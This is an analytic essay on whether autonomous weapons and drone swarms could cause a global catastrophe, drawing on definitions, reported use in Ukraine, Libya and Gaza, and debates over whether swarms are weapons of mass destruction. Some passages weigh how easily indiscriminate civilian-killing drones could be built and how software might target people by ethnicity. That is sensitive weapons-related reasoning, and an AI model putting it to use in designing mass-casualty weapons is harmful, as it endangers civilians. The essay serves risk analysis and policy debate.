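# Can autonomous weapons and drone swarms become a global catastrophic risk?

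## The question and the terms it needs

A lethal autonomous weapon, once activated by a person, selects and attacks targets without further human approval. Navies have had such weapons for decades, mostly guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship. Small armed drones have changed what people worry about, because they cost far less than missiles or aircraft, factories can make them in very large numbers, and software increasingly does the work of a pilot. Some researchers have therefore asked whether such weapons, built by the million or the billion, could kill as many people as a nuclear war or help bring down civilisation. Others think this fear is misplaced, because defences would cope or because other weapons and other kinds of AI are far more dangerous.

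Much of this disagreement comes from people using the same words for different things. An "autonomous weapon" can mean a ship's gun or a drone that hunts individual people, and a "global catastrophe" can mean a million deaths or the death of nearly everyone.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

The usual starting point is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, the US Department of Defense's policy on the subject since 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". The Pentagon reissued the policy in January 2023 and kept the old definition (Human Rights Watch, 2023). The fuller wording printed by DefenseScoop (2023) includes weapons that an operator can override, so a weapon can be supervised and still count as autonomous.

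The International Committee of the Red Cross, the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, defines an autonomous weapon in nearly the same way, as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. The Red Cross puts more emphasis on what the user does not know. The weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general target profile, so the person who launched it cannot say exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

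Both definitions depend on who selects the target. Under the American policy, a semi-autonomous weapon may engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. In practice, this boundary quickly becomes unclear. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of a brigade that sends drones against a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then search the area for single tanks, or whether that would mean the machine, rather than the commander, was selecting the targets.

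Whether a weapon operates autonomously depends as much on its orders as on its engineering. The American company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack, so, as Just Security points out, a weapon that could be autonomous reportedly operates as a semi-autonomous one. Capability matters more than current rules when assessing catastrophic risk, because a government at war can change its rules much faster than it can build a fleet. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. No revised version appears to be public as of early October 2026.

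The definition is also very wide. It covers the ship's gun, and arguably the Israeli Harpy, a drone that has hunted enemy radars since the early 1990s. Neither could plausibly kill millions. In his 2020 essay *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, divides the weapons into those that attack people, those that attack crewed vehicles and installations, and those that attack other autonomous weapons. When he worries about mass killing, he is mostly worried about the lethal weapons aimed at people. Crewed vehicles and bases are more likely to be lawful military targets, and damage to them, however large, falls mainly on an army.

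### Drones and swarms

Much of the fighting in current wars involves two kinds of drone. A first-person-view (FPV) drone is small and cheap, and a pilot flies it while watching through its camera. A one-way attack drone, such as the Iranian-designed Shahed-136, flies much further and is destroyed when it hits its target. Either kind can be more or less autonomous. An FPV drone is not an autonomous weapon if its pilot chooses the target and steers it all the way in, no matter how many of them an army launches.

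A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate towards a shared goal. The American military's trial of 103 small Perdix drones, released from aircraft, fits this definition because the drones made decisions collectively and adapted their formation, as *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) reports. Many attacks that newspapers call swarms do not fit this definition. Commentators spoke of a swarm when a group of homemade drones attacked Russian forces in Syria in January 2018, but those drones may have arrived together without coordinating.

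Autonomy and coordination are separate properties. A swarm can coordinate its movements while a person approves each strike, and a single drone can choose its own target. For very large attacks, autonomy matters more because each drone no longer needs a pilot. Flying a million piloted drones at once would take roughly a million pilots. Coordination may help drones divide up targets or get past a defence, but a badly coordinated mass of autonomous drones could still kill a great many people.

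### How many deaths make a global catastrophe

Maas and colleagues define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least one million people, across at least several regions of the world, within minutes to several years. They count a series of directly connected events as one catastrophe, so a war that spread from continent to continent would qualify even if no single campaign did.

They chose one million knowing that the field has not agreed on a threshold. An influential earlier definition, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, set no exact threshold. Under it, a disaster that killed 10,000 people might not count, while one that killed ten million, or destroyed ten trillion dollars of wealth, would count even if some region escaped unharmed. One million deaths falls between the two. For many of the dangers this field studies, the exact number hardly matters,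 because the event would kill hundreds of millions or nobody. Maas and colleagues point out that it matters more for weapons, because a plausible scenario may end with several hundred thousand dead or with a few million.

Under the alternative test in dollars, a terrorist campaign or a short war that wrecked world trade could count as a global catastrophe even with a modest death toll. Aguirre puts the full cost of the September 11, 2001 attacks in the trillions of dollars, although they killed about 3,000 people. Deaths are the better measure for weapons whose purpose is to kill. One million deaths works well as a floor because it rules out any swarm too weak to kill ten million.

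Two worse outcomes lie above that threshold. Civilisational collapse is the lasting loss of the institutions, trade and technology that support most of the world's population. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The three levels differ greatly in scale. A million deaths is about one person in eight thousand, and civilisation has survived losses many times larger. An argument that swarms could kill a million people therefore does not show that they could end civilisation.

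Russia's war in Ukraine is the obvious case to test against the threshold. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters story from the autumn of 2026, cites an estimate that drones account for about 70% of Russian casualties. That is a very large share for a weapon that was barely used in ground combat a decade earlier. But casualties include the wounded, and the figure is a share of one side's losses, so we can't tell from it how many people drones have killed.

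The more important reason the war falls short is that its deaths are concentrated in one part of the world. Even if the dead on both sides passed one million, nearly all of them would have died there, most of them soldiers near a front. Countries elsewhere still grow food, run factories, lend money and take in refugees, and a devastated country relies heavily on that help to recover. A catastrophe becomes global when it begins to exhaust the countries that would provide such help. A war with losses like Ukraine's could do that if it spread, if several such wars happened at once, or conceivably if the fighting cut off food and killed large numbers of people abroad.

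This test measures scale, not moral weight. A genocide confined to one country could kill a million people and still not count as a global catastrophe. Anyone who thinks drones might make such a crime easier has a serious reason to oppose them, whether or not the risk is global.

### Where the question came from

States began to discuss autonomous weapons in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Early opponents mostly asked whether a machine could obey the laws of war and whether killing by machine violates human dignity. Maas and colleagues observe that they said much less about how many people such weapons might kill. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter against autonomous weapons, signed by hundreds of scientists, which brought AI researchers into the debate.

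In 2017 the same institute released "Slaughterbots", a short fictional film in which a tiny drone identifies and kills a specific man, and terrorists later send drones to attack a university campus. Several million people had watched it by early 2018. The film shifted attention from individual decisions to kill to the size of an attack, and campaigners began to describe swarms as weapons of mass destruction. The military analyst Paul Scharre replied that nobody should fear slaughterbots, and the physicist Max Tegmark, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others responded to him.

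Some in the AI safety community raised a different objection. They held that autonomous weapons could never threaten humanity's existence and so distracted from superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything), which could. Aguirre wrote his essay in 2020 because he still found that scepticism among effective altruists, who try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good.

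The charge of distraction consists of two claims that are easily confused. One is factual, that swarms cannot cause extinction, and the other is about priorities, that people with limited time should work on the dangers that can. Someone could accept both and still think it quite possible that swarms would kill several million people.

### Turchin's four conditions

Alexey Turchin, who studies risks of human extinction, took up the factual claim in 2018. Turchin, in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, does not try to refute the sceptics. He grants that their objections are partly right and asks what would have to change for each to stop being right. "Drones are too expensive", for instance, is a statement about prices, and prices fall. In his summary the exercise leaves four conditions under which swarms could become a global catastrophic risk:

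- Sceptics expect superintelligence to arrive before anyone could build swarms of the necessary size. So artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, must come late relative to narrower AI and to manufacturing.
- Drones cost too much to build in such numbers. They must therefore become very cheap, below one dollar each in the summary, though the body of the paper allows up to ten.
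- People can protect themselves against drones. Defence must lag behind attack.
- No state is likely to build a huge drone force and turn it on civilians. The world's military posture, meaning what states build, deploy and plan to do with their forces, must come to favour swarms as a strategic offensive weapon able to kill civilians.

The body of the paper includes a fifth objection, that small drones cannot fly far, and a matching condition, that they gain range or that larger craft carry them. The summary omits both, but the objection still matters because drones that cannot reach people are harmless, whatever they cost.

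Arguing this way is useful because each condition can be checked against events. But it cannot show that the conditions are likely, or that a catastrophe would follow if they were all met. The conditions are also linked. An arms race in swarms would change military posture, and the large orders it brought would lower prices. Early AGI might speed up the design of both drones and defences.

Turchin asks about a catastrophe that kills all or almost all human beings, which is thousands of times worse than one million deaths. His price condition comes from asking what it would cost to attack everyone on Earth. At the lower threshold, an attack would need far fewer drones, and they would not have to be nearly as cheap. Failing to meet his conditions would therefore be strong evidence against extinction by drone, but much weaker evidence against a catastrophe with a few million dead.

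He doubts that drone swarms would cause human extinction. He thinks swarms alone could do so only if AGI comes late, states build up very large stocks of drones, and an accidental command sends them against all humans indiscriminately. He puts the chance at about 1%.

The 1% figure is a judgement, not the output of a model. Turchin assigns no probability to any link in the chain and does not say over how many years the 1% applies. Working backwards shows how imprecise it is. If the four conditions were independent and extinction followed whenever all of them held, a total of 1% would require a chance of roughly 32% for each (0.32⁴ ≈ 0.01). With 18% for each, the total would be about 0.1%, and with 50% it would be just over 6%. Nobody can confidently tell 18% from 50% on a question like whether defences will lag, and the conditions are not independent anyway. The estimate is best read as Turchin's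 view that extinction by this route is unlikely but should not be dismissed.

He is more confident that military robots are much likelier to contribute to a catastrophe with several causes than to cause one alone. He has in mind above all a new world war in which states also use nuclear and biological weapons. A society that could have survived any one of these weapons alone might then collapse when swarms are added. He gives no figures, so this is only a ranking, but it is hard to dispute because drones would have to do much less to contribute to a catastrophe than to cause one.

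Aguirre is more alarmed about the weapons themselves. He considers some autonomous weapons that target people to be scalable weapons of mass destruction, and therefore "a nascent catastrophic risk". He also expects autonomous weapons to make wars, including nuclear war, more likely to start and to escalate.

Maas and colleagues think swarms alone are unlikely to kill even one million people in the near term, given states' production capacity, the cost, and the more destructive weapons states already have. They allow for exceptions in less explored cases, such as the use of autonomous weapons in genocide or mass repression.

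### Sole cause and contributor

Drones could play a part in a global catastrophe in two ways. They could be its sole cause, killing people in several regions on a scale that meets the threshold without help from other weapons. They could also contribute to another catastrophe by making it more likely or worse. Aguirre asserts that both are possible, while Maas and colleagues doubt only that drones could be the sole cause any time soon.

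The two claims need different evidence. Whether drones could be the sole cause of a global catastrophe depends largely on how many there are, what they cost, how many get through defences, and whether any government or group would want to use them that way. All four of Turchin's conditions bear on this claim. Showing that drones could contribute to a catastrophe requires far less. Drones that cost several hundred dollars each, in numbers that armies already buy, could help to start a war between nuclear powers or make one harder to stop. A defence that destroyed 95 of every 100 drones might make mass killing by swarm infeasible, but one of the remaining five could still hit an early-warning radar and lead a government to believe that a nuclear attack had begun.

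The weaker claim, that drones contribute, can be too easy to satisfy. Trucks, rifles and radios contribute to every large war, and nobody calls them catastrophic risks. The claim is informative only if the war would have been less likely or less deadly had the same states relied on their other weapons. Drones' share of casualties in Ukraine does not settle that, because artillery would have killed some of the soldiers whom drones killed, and the war began before drones dominated it.

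## How far drones already choose targets and act together

As long as every drone needs a pilot, the size of an attack depends on how many trained people an army has. Even the smallest drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it unless it follows a pre-programmed path, according to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a March 2026 Economist article published in The Straits Times.

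Suppose, for illustration, that a crew of six carries out ten attacks a day. A million attacks in one day would take 100,000 crews, or 600,000 people. If software flew the drones and a person spent 30 seconds approving each attack, about 8,300 people could approve a million attacks in an hour. If the drones also selected their own targets, no one would need to approve the attacks.

Autonomy removes the shortage of pilots but leaves the other limits in place. People still have to build the drones, store them, move them within range and launch them, and part of each crew of six already does this kind of work.

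### From piloting to target selection

Most small attack drones in Ukraine still have a human pilot. Felix Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, writes that people fly them over a radio link or a fibre-optic cable and let software control at most the final leg. Observers often overestimate how autonomous drones are. When Ukraine struck air bases deep inside Russia in 2025, in an operation it called "Spider web", some people on social media credited artificial intelligence. Winberg's *We Have the Technology* recounts that Ukraine's security service then released videos and details, which suggested that the drones followed pre-planned routes with satellite guidance and that pilots steered them onto the aircraft.

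The simplest form of autonomy covers the last seconds of flight. A pilot marks a target, and software keeps the drone on it if jamming cuts the link. Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a person has chosen the target. The American company Auterion has supplied Ukraine with tens of thousands of kits that do this. Its chief executive, Lorenz Meier, told The Decoder that drones with the kit hit their targets every time in early use, though he did not expect that to last. He said the rate was 20 to 40% for piloted drones that had lost their connection. These figures come from the seller, and they compare the kit with drones that had lost their link, the situation in which it should help most.

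Jamming also blocks satellite navigation, so engineers have built drones that navigate by camera, comparing the ground below with stored pictures. American Tomahawk cruise missiles used the same principle in the 1980s, according to *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals specifications of Russia's AI-powered V2U strike drone* reports that the V2U, a Russian winged attack drone, navigates this way. A person may still choose the target of a drone that navigates by camera.

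A human operator decides much less with Ukraine's Hornet drones. Ukraine can launch hundreds of them towards a rough area more than 100 miles away, and onboard AI then directs them onto Russian military targets as they find them, according to Nick Brown of the defence publisher Janes, in a BBC report quoted in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026). If Brown is right, a Hornet used like this is a lethal autonomous weapon under the usual definition, because nobody approves the specific target it strikes. It is unclear from his account whether an operator watches the final approach and could call off the strike.

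A Swedish test, flown in January and reported in the press in September 2026, shows the same arrangement in more detail. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes a drone from BAE Systems Bofors running software from the start-up Scaleout. The drone searched for about 200 seconds, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle above the other objects it had found, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The mission took less than 320 seconds. People had set its parameters and pressed the start button, and a pilot stood by to take over. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that the drone also depended on a map a person had drawn.

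Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes what seems to be a separate winter flight, in which the drone pursued its target with no operator involved. Both accounts rely on the company's own material. NATO provided 100,000 euros, training and access to test sites, but as of the September reports it had not placed an order, and the system had not been used in combat.

### Selection without supervision

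The V2U is the best-known candidate for a drone that hunts for targets without human supervision. Ukraine's military intelligence agency disclosed its construction in June 2025, when Russian forces were using it on the Sumy front, and called its key feature an ability to "autonomously search for and select targets" (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). Wreckage can show what a drone is built to do, but not how often its crews let it do so. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* is more cautious, saying that the camera and computer make autonomous selection possible if the Russians trained the software well. An operator can also take over and fly the V2U manually.

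Stronger evidence may have come in August 2026. Katola (2026) reports that a Russian drone chose its own target and killed three people. Ukrainian investigators found a commercial computer module in the wreckage, with unencrypted object-recognition software. The code is better evidence of autonomy than a parts list because it can show what the drone was programmed to look for. But code alone would not rule out an operator who watched and let the attack proceed, and the investigators belong to one side of the war.

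Some weapons in the Ukraine war probably already select their own targets in combat, but it is hard to say how many. tportal's Croatian report *Upozorenje iz Ukrajine o opasnom oružju* says that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, said in mid-2026 that both sides were in the first phases of combat testing AI that chooses a target and decides to attack. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) wrote in September that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield. She thought it plausible that hundreds to thousands of them would operate on one battlefield within a few years.

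A supervised drone may also become unsupervised during its flight. Armies want autonomy largely because jamming cuts the link to the operator, and an operator without a link cannot override the drone. The remaining human control is the commander's earlier choice of the area in which the drone looks for targets. Choosing a stretch of road that only military lorries use in effect chooses the targets, whereas choosing a city district leaves that decision almost entirely to the drone.

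### The Libyan case

In March 2021, the UN's Panel of Experts on Libya reported that drones had attacked forces retreating from the fighting around Tripoli in 2020. It named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter, as an example of a lethal autonomous weapon used there, and described such weapons as able to attack without a data link to an operator. Many people consider this the first autonomous attack on humans, and newspapers went further than the panel by calling it the first killing by an autonomous drone.

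The panel documented the Kargu-2's presence in Libya and described its use against the retreating forces. It did not show that any Kargu-2 was choosing its own targets at the time, or state outright that one had killed somebody while doing so. The manufacturer, STM, has said that an operator must give the order to attack. The panel may still have been right, since a weapon that can attack without a link to its operator might well have done so. But that capability and the casualties in the same campaign are not enough to document an autonomous killing. The Russian strike that Katola reported is a better candidate because it was one particular attack and investigators could read the software.

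### Swarms and mass launches

Drones form a swarm when they coordinate, and the coordination can be quite primitive. Britain's Brimstone missile, in service for more than 20 years, can divide targets within a salvo so that the first missile takes the most important one and the second takes the next. V2U drones do something similar by sight. Each has wings of a different colour, which sets its place in the order. If the second drone sees the first one miss, it takes over the target. But according to The Straits Times, a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may go out of turn and take its followers with it.

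Ukraine's systems coordinate by radio. Pasika, made by the Lviv company Sine Engineering, lets FPV drones fly themselves to a chosen area and circle there, in contact with one another. They wait for the order to strike targets that the operator has identified. A National Guard operator has praised it for stopping massed Russian assaults. Swarmer, another company working in Ukraine, reportedly had its first success in September 2025, when a single operator in charge of a scout drone and two bombers used the scout to find a target that the bombers then attacked automatically.

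Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, write that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. They acknowledge that they develop such systems themselves. The software can be used without a swarm, and they do not say how many of the missions involved one. In the kind of operation they describe, the operator confirms the target and makes the final decision. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, a secondary account, reports that Swarmer's drones decide among themselves which attacks first and when. Both descriptions can be true if a person picks the target and the software handles the order and timing of the attack.

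The human had the same role in the British Army's trial. Dstl, the defence ministry's research laboratory, reported in September 2026 that soldiers had spent eight weeks experimenting with eight drones that they commanded as a group, with an emphasis on surveillance. In an earlier demonstration in Wales, apparently of one of the systems involved, two scout drones searched a valley for mock armoured vehicles, an operator confirmed the target, and an armed drone then carried out a simulated strike. UNIAN's *Перша країна світу випробувала повністю автономний рій дронів*, which relays a report in The Telegraph, calls this swarm fully autonomous in its title but also reports that the operator confirmed the target.

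Israel's operation in Gaza in May 2021 is harder to classify. Kallenborn, in *Swarming Drones*, calls it the first use of a drone swarm in combat by any state. *The Economist* agrees, and reports that the Israeli military used the drones to track down Hamas groups that were firing rockets. It adds that outsiders do not know how the drones communicated with one another. A group of drones is a swarm only if its members communicate or use some substitute for communication, so outsiders cannot fully confirm the label. It is also unclear from public descriptions whether the drones selected anyone to attack or only found people for human commanders.

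In its largest attacks, Russia launches several hundred one-way attack drones at a time, mostly along routes programmed in advance. Such a wave can exhaust a defence even if the drones don't coordinate with each other. In March 2026 Russian military commentators described Ukrainian strikes with 300 to 400 drones over a narrow front. The Economist wrote that swarms may have played a role, but the number of drones launched doesn't show that they acted together, and the commentators gave no evidence of coordination.

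Reported swarms are far smaller. In Auterion's live-fire test in Florida in January 2026, one operator commanded three drones against three targets, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test*. Defense and Munitions notes that the operator assigned the objectives and authorised the use of force. The Defense Post describes another Auterion demonstration with ten drones, also under human supervision. Swarmer says it has tested 25. Jennings's *Sweden to field fast-tracked 'swarming drone' capability, says defence minister* reports that the minister has announced a Saab system with which one soldier could control up to 100 drones, but this is a stated capacity, and nobody has shown a swarm of that size in combat.

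The Perdix trial used 103 small, unarmed drones, more than any of the armed demonstrations. Chinese state media have described swarms of similar size or larger, but outsiders can hardly check these claims. Some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of tens of drones are still two or three years away, mainly because the radio networks that let drones share data are hard to scale up.

This is only mildly reassuring, since mass killing does not depend on coordination. Drones that did not coordinate would often attack the same people, which would lower the death toll, but it could still be large. A drone's ability to reliably find and kill a person by itself matters more than its ability to coordinate with a thousand others.

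### Whether indiscriminate killing is the easier task

Choussat argues that killing civilians at random is much easier for an autonomous drone than fighting a war. On a battlefield, the drone has to avoid its own side's troops, see through camouflage, ignore decoys and recognise the weak points of armoured vehicles. He thinks that only people can do all of this for now, which is why armies still use pilots. A drone sent to kill civilians at random can skip nearly all of it, because it only has to recognise and reach any human being.

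Choussat adds that the other abilities already exist. Since at least 2022, drones have been able to map the inside of buildings and find people there, such as hostages. These drones typically cost tens of thousands of dollars, partly because they must survive and report back, and he expects a disposable version to be far cheaper. He thinks the remaining step is to combine the parts in a small machine, which most states don't want to do.

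If he is right, we can infer little about the danger to civilians from the slow progress of battlefield autonomy. Armies could struggle with friendly fire for years, leading observers to conclude wrongly that the whole technology was immature.

His comparison of the two tasks seems sound. Readers of the version on the forum LessWrong, *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology*, mostly disputed other parts of the argument. One commenter argued that identification would remain a critical limit, because armies nearly always want to kill combatants and spare nearby civilians, and anyone willing to kill everyone in an area already has other means. Choussat replied that this does not apply to terrorism, or to a government that wants to deter an enemy by threatening its population. He also worried about what he called a "targeting tax". A drone that can tell people apart needs better sensors and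 more computing power, so builders who don't care whom their drones kill can always make them more cheaply.

The commenter and Choussat are partly addressing different questions, since the commenter is discussing who would want such a weapon and Choussat is discussing how hard it would be to make. A weapon that is easy to build can still attract few buyers, in this case because most wars are fought with an army's own soldiers, or people it hopes to govern, close to the target, and an indiscriminate drone threatens them too.

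Another commenter agreed that only engineering stands in the way but said the engineering is very hard and needs repeated testing. Terrorist groups have few top engineers, intelligence services watch them, and large, expensive projects are difficult to hide. Choussat conceded that terrorists would not be the first to acquire the technology, but he expects them to get it once several armies have made the drones a standard product, much as the Houthis in Yemen came to launch Shaheds they had not invented. They therefore disagree about whether any major military will mass-produce an indiscriminate version, or a battlefield version that others could easily strip down.

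A commenter on *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* made an older version of the sceptical argument. Three years after the film "Slaughterbots", nobody seemed to be developing such drones publicly, which suggested that they were neither so easy to make nor so useful. Part of this is now out of date, since both sides in Ukraine are testing drones that select targets. The rest still has some force, because about nine years after the film, no state has publicly fielded a tiny disposable drone that searches buildings for people to kill. Either the integration is harder than Choussat thinks, or hardly anyone has wanted such a drone.

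### How reliable the drones are

Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, says that Russia already uses AI-equipped drones against Zaporizhzhia and Kyiv, but that automatic target recognition still produces a significant number of errors. UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026), which relays his comments from the BBC, gives no error rate and does not separate the kinds of error. A drone that attacks a civilian bus instead of an army lorry has failed as a battlefield weapon, but it has worked for somebody who wants to kill civilians. A drone that dives at a shadow fails for both kinds of user. Only errors like the shadow count against Choussat, and nobody has published how common they are.

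We can learn little from demonstrations about how reliably drones find and hit targets. In the Florida test, three drones hit three targets, but drones that each hit only half the time would do the same in one trial out of eight (0.5³ = 0.125). Companies also choose the conditions and are more likely to publicise successes. Scaleout's drone looked for three types of military vehicle in open, snowy country, and the company warns that camouflage, Arctic conditions or new kinds of target will degrade the software over time. Success at finding vehicles on snow is weak evidence that drones could find people inside buildings.

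Failures also compound over a complete mission. Suppose a drone must navigate, search, recognise a target, approach it and strike, and each step works 90% of the time. The whole mission then succeeds about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). At 70% per step, it succeeds about 17% of the time.

A 17% success rate is far too low for a weapon meant to destroy one important target, but it would not rule out mass killing, which would take roughly six drones for every success. Shared failures are a more serious problem for an attacker. Thousands of drones with the same software have the same blind spots, so weather, lighting or a type of building that defeats one may defeat most of them. An attacker could not rule this out with a successful test of eight or 25 drones, and the large, varied trials needed would be difficult to keep secret.

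That obstacle is serious for a terrorist group but much smaller for a state at war. Russia and Ukraine test their drones against a real enemy every day and change the software when it fails. Most of this experience comes from attacking soldiers, vehicles and fixed targets near a front, and only some of it would carry over to hunting civilians. But a government with that experience would still start far ahead of anyone working from Choussat's description, and it could run the remaining trials inside an ordinary military programme.

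## Whether a drone swarm is a weapon of mass destruction

An attacker who accepts a high failure rate can still kill many people by launching enough drones, and several writers have concluded that a large autonomous swarm is a weapon of mass destruction. That term has never had a settled meaning. The website Defence and Security traces its first known use to a 1937 remark by the Archbishop of Canterbury, Cosmo Gordon Lang, about the air raid on Guernica. A 1977 UN resolution lists atomic, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons, and adds any future weapon "comparable in destructive effect". The scholar Seth Carus found 20 definitions within the US government.

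Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, a study for a US Air Force research centre, finds that existing definitions give little help in classifying a new weapon. A list of weapon types gives no basis for deciding what to add. A definition by effect would include the airliners of September 11, 2001. The UN's comparison with known weapons of mass destruction also fails, because a chemical or biological weapon can be used to kill one person, as a toxin was in the assassination of the Bulgarian dissident Georgi Markov, and a handgun can do the same. Kallenborn therefore asks why people treat these weapons as a separate category, and whether the same reasons apply to swarms.

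### Kallenborn's argument

His case has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Builders can enlarge an armed, fully autonomous swarm until it passes any threshold for mass casualties.
2. Such a swarm cannot reliably tell civilians from soldiers.
3. Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons share both traits.
4. Armed, fully autonomous swarms therefore belong in the same class.

"Fully autonomous" here means the drones both move and choose targets by themselves. Kallenborn excludes unarmed swarms and swarms whose targets a person selects.

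He argues that drones are a familiar technology and that the main limit on a swarm's size is its coordination software. A swarm of 10,000 heavily armed drones would pass almost any threshold for mass destruction. In a shorter article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he points to Intel's flying displays, which grew from 100 drones in 2016 to 2,018 in 2018. Those displays are weak evidence because, as he notes in his own study, the thousand or so drones at the 2018 Winter Olympics followed a program and did not communicate, so they were not a true swarm. He also concedes that the harm would depend heavily on defences. The premise is about what a swarm could do if somebody built it and enough of its drones got through.

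A very large swarm is more likely to discriminate poorly between targets. One person cannot follow what thousands of drones are seeing, so its owner has a strong reason to let the drones choose their own targets. They would then have to tell a rifle from a rake, sometimes through smoke or rain. Even a man with a rifle may be a farmer, and a soldier may be too badly wounded to be a lawful target. The roboticist Noel Sharkey said in 2012 that machines might manage some of this, in narrow circumstances, within 50 years. Another roboticist, Ronald Arkin, thinks they may one day do it better than people, partly because a replaceable machine can take the risk of holding its fire. Kallenborn reports that both sides doubted it would happen soon. The errors that Rob Lee describes in Russia's AI-equipped drones suggest they have been right so far.

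Kallenborn is inconsistent about whether swarms will always be unable to distinguish civilians from soldiers. In the short article he calls this inability inherent, but in the full study he says it will hold in the near term and that better technology may change it. He also accepts that warships on the open sea are easier to recognise, and that a swarm sent where there are few civilians will probably kill few of them. Whether a swarm is a weapon of mass destruction then depends on its software and where its owner sends it, whereas a nuclear bomb is one whatever its software.

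Viveros Álvarez (2024), a lawyer who has served on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, goes further in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*. She argues that no operator can meaningfully control a swarm of thousands of drones, so such a swarm will always be indiscriminate. This seems too strong, because a commander can limit where and when a swarm operates without following each drone.

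Her example of how errors spread is more persuasive. One drone mistakes a school bus for a target and passes the mistake to the other drones, which then attack more school buses. Shared errors like this are much worse than scattered ones. In a 2021 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Kallenborn worries that even a 0.1% chance of hitting the wrong target adds up across a swarm. For 10,000 drones, that means about ten wrong targets, which is terrible but far short of mass destruction.

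The third premise is mostly sound. Wind can carry a chemical weapon into a town, and by Kallenborn's figures the bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed about 20,000 soldiers and between 70,000 and 126,000 civilians. His study, however, gives another reason why people treat nuclear, chemical and biological weapons separately. These weapons harm people through radiation, poisoning or disease, which can continue long after the attack and which call for special protection such as masks and vaccines. Swarms would normally use ordinary munitions, so they don't meet this criterion, which the short article omits.

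Swarms resemble existing weapons of mass destruction in two respects and differ in a third, so whether they belong in that class depends on which respects matter. Kallenborn partly accepts this. He says an organisation concerned with protective equipment has no reason to work on swarms, but one that tries to prevent mass-casualty terrorism does.

The two shared traits may also make the definition too broad. Second World War bomber fleets killed very large numbers of civilians and could not aim well enough to spare them. Kallenborn quotes the philosopher C. A. J. Coady, who held that conventional bombing need not be indiscriminate, whereas weapons of mass destruction are indiscriminate by nature. But by Kallenborn's own account, an autonomous swarm need not be indiscriminate either if its software improves or it fights only at sea.

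### One person's decision

Aguirre focuses more on how many people have to take part in the killing. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, he counts a weapon as one of mass destruction if a single person can use it to directly kill many people without needing much support, such as an army to command. *10 Reasons Why Autonomous Weapons Must be Stopped* (Jones, 2021), published by Aguirre's institute, explains that an army with twice as many guns needs twice as many soldiers to do twice as much harm, whereas one person could activate an autonomous swarm of any size.

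Soldiers can also refuse, desert or talk. A massacre with rifles needs many willing killers, and a leader may not find enough of them. Aguirre points out that a weapon that always obeys removes this barrier to atrocities, although a weapon that could disobey its user would be dangerous in another way.

He rejects the idea that a weapon of mass destruction must be indiscriminate. A good counterexample would be a biological weapon that attacked only people with certain genetic markers. Nearly everyone would still call it a weapon of mass destruction, and many would find it more frightening than one that infected people at random.

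The word "support" is a problem for Aguirre's own test. A nuclear weapon needs factories, guards and crews, and a large swarm needs people to build, store, transport and launch it. The test works only if we count the people needed during the attack and ignore everyone who prepared it. Even then, whether a weapon passes is a matter of degree. A few hijackers killed about 3,000 people in 2001, so Kallenborn's complaint about airliners applies to Aguirre's definition too. The test is more useful as a scale of how many people each willing participant can kill. Rifles are near the bottom and nuclear weapons near the top, and removing the pilots would move drones a long way up.

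### Discrimination by law and by appearance

Kallenborn classes drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction partly because they discriminate poorly between targets. Aguirre thinks they discriminate much better than other weapons of mass destruction, will keep improving, and are therefore more likely to be used. An attacker who could pick out an ethnic group, a uniform or a list of individuals would find the killing easier to justify. He grants that a more responsible government could use the same ability to spare children and the wounded.

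The two men are partly talking about different tasks. Telling a combatant from a civilian requires judgement about what a person is doing and whether he has surrendered or is hurt. Picking out people by their clothes or faces requires much less judgement, so a drone could do it crudely while failing badly at telling combatants from civilians. Kallenborn relies on both ideas. He calls autonomous swarms indiscriminate, but he also warns that some governments may want them for genocide, because ethnicity often has visible signs that software may be able to detect.

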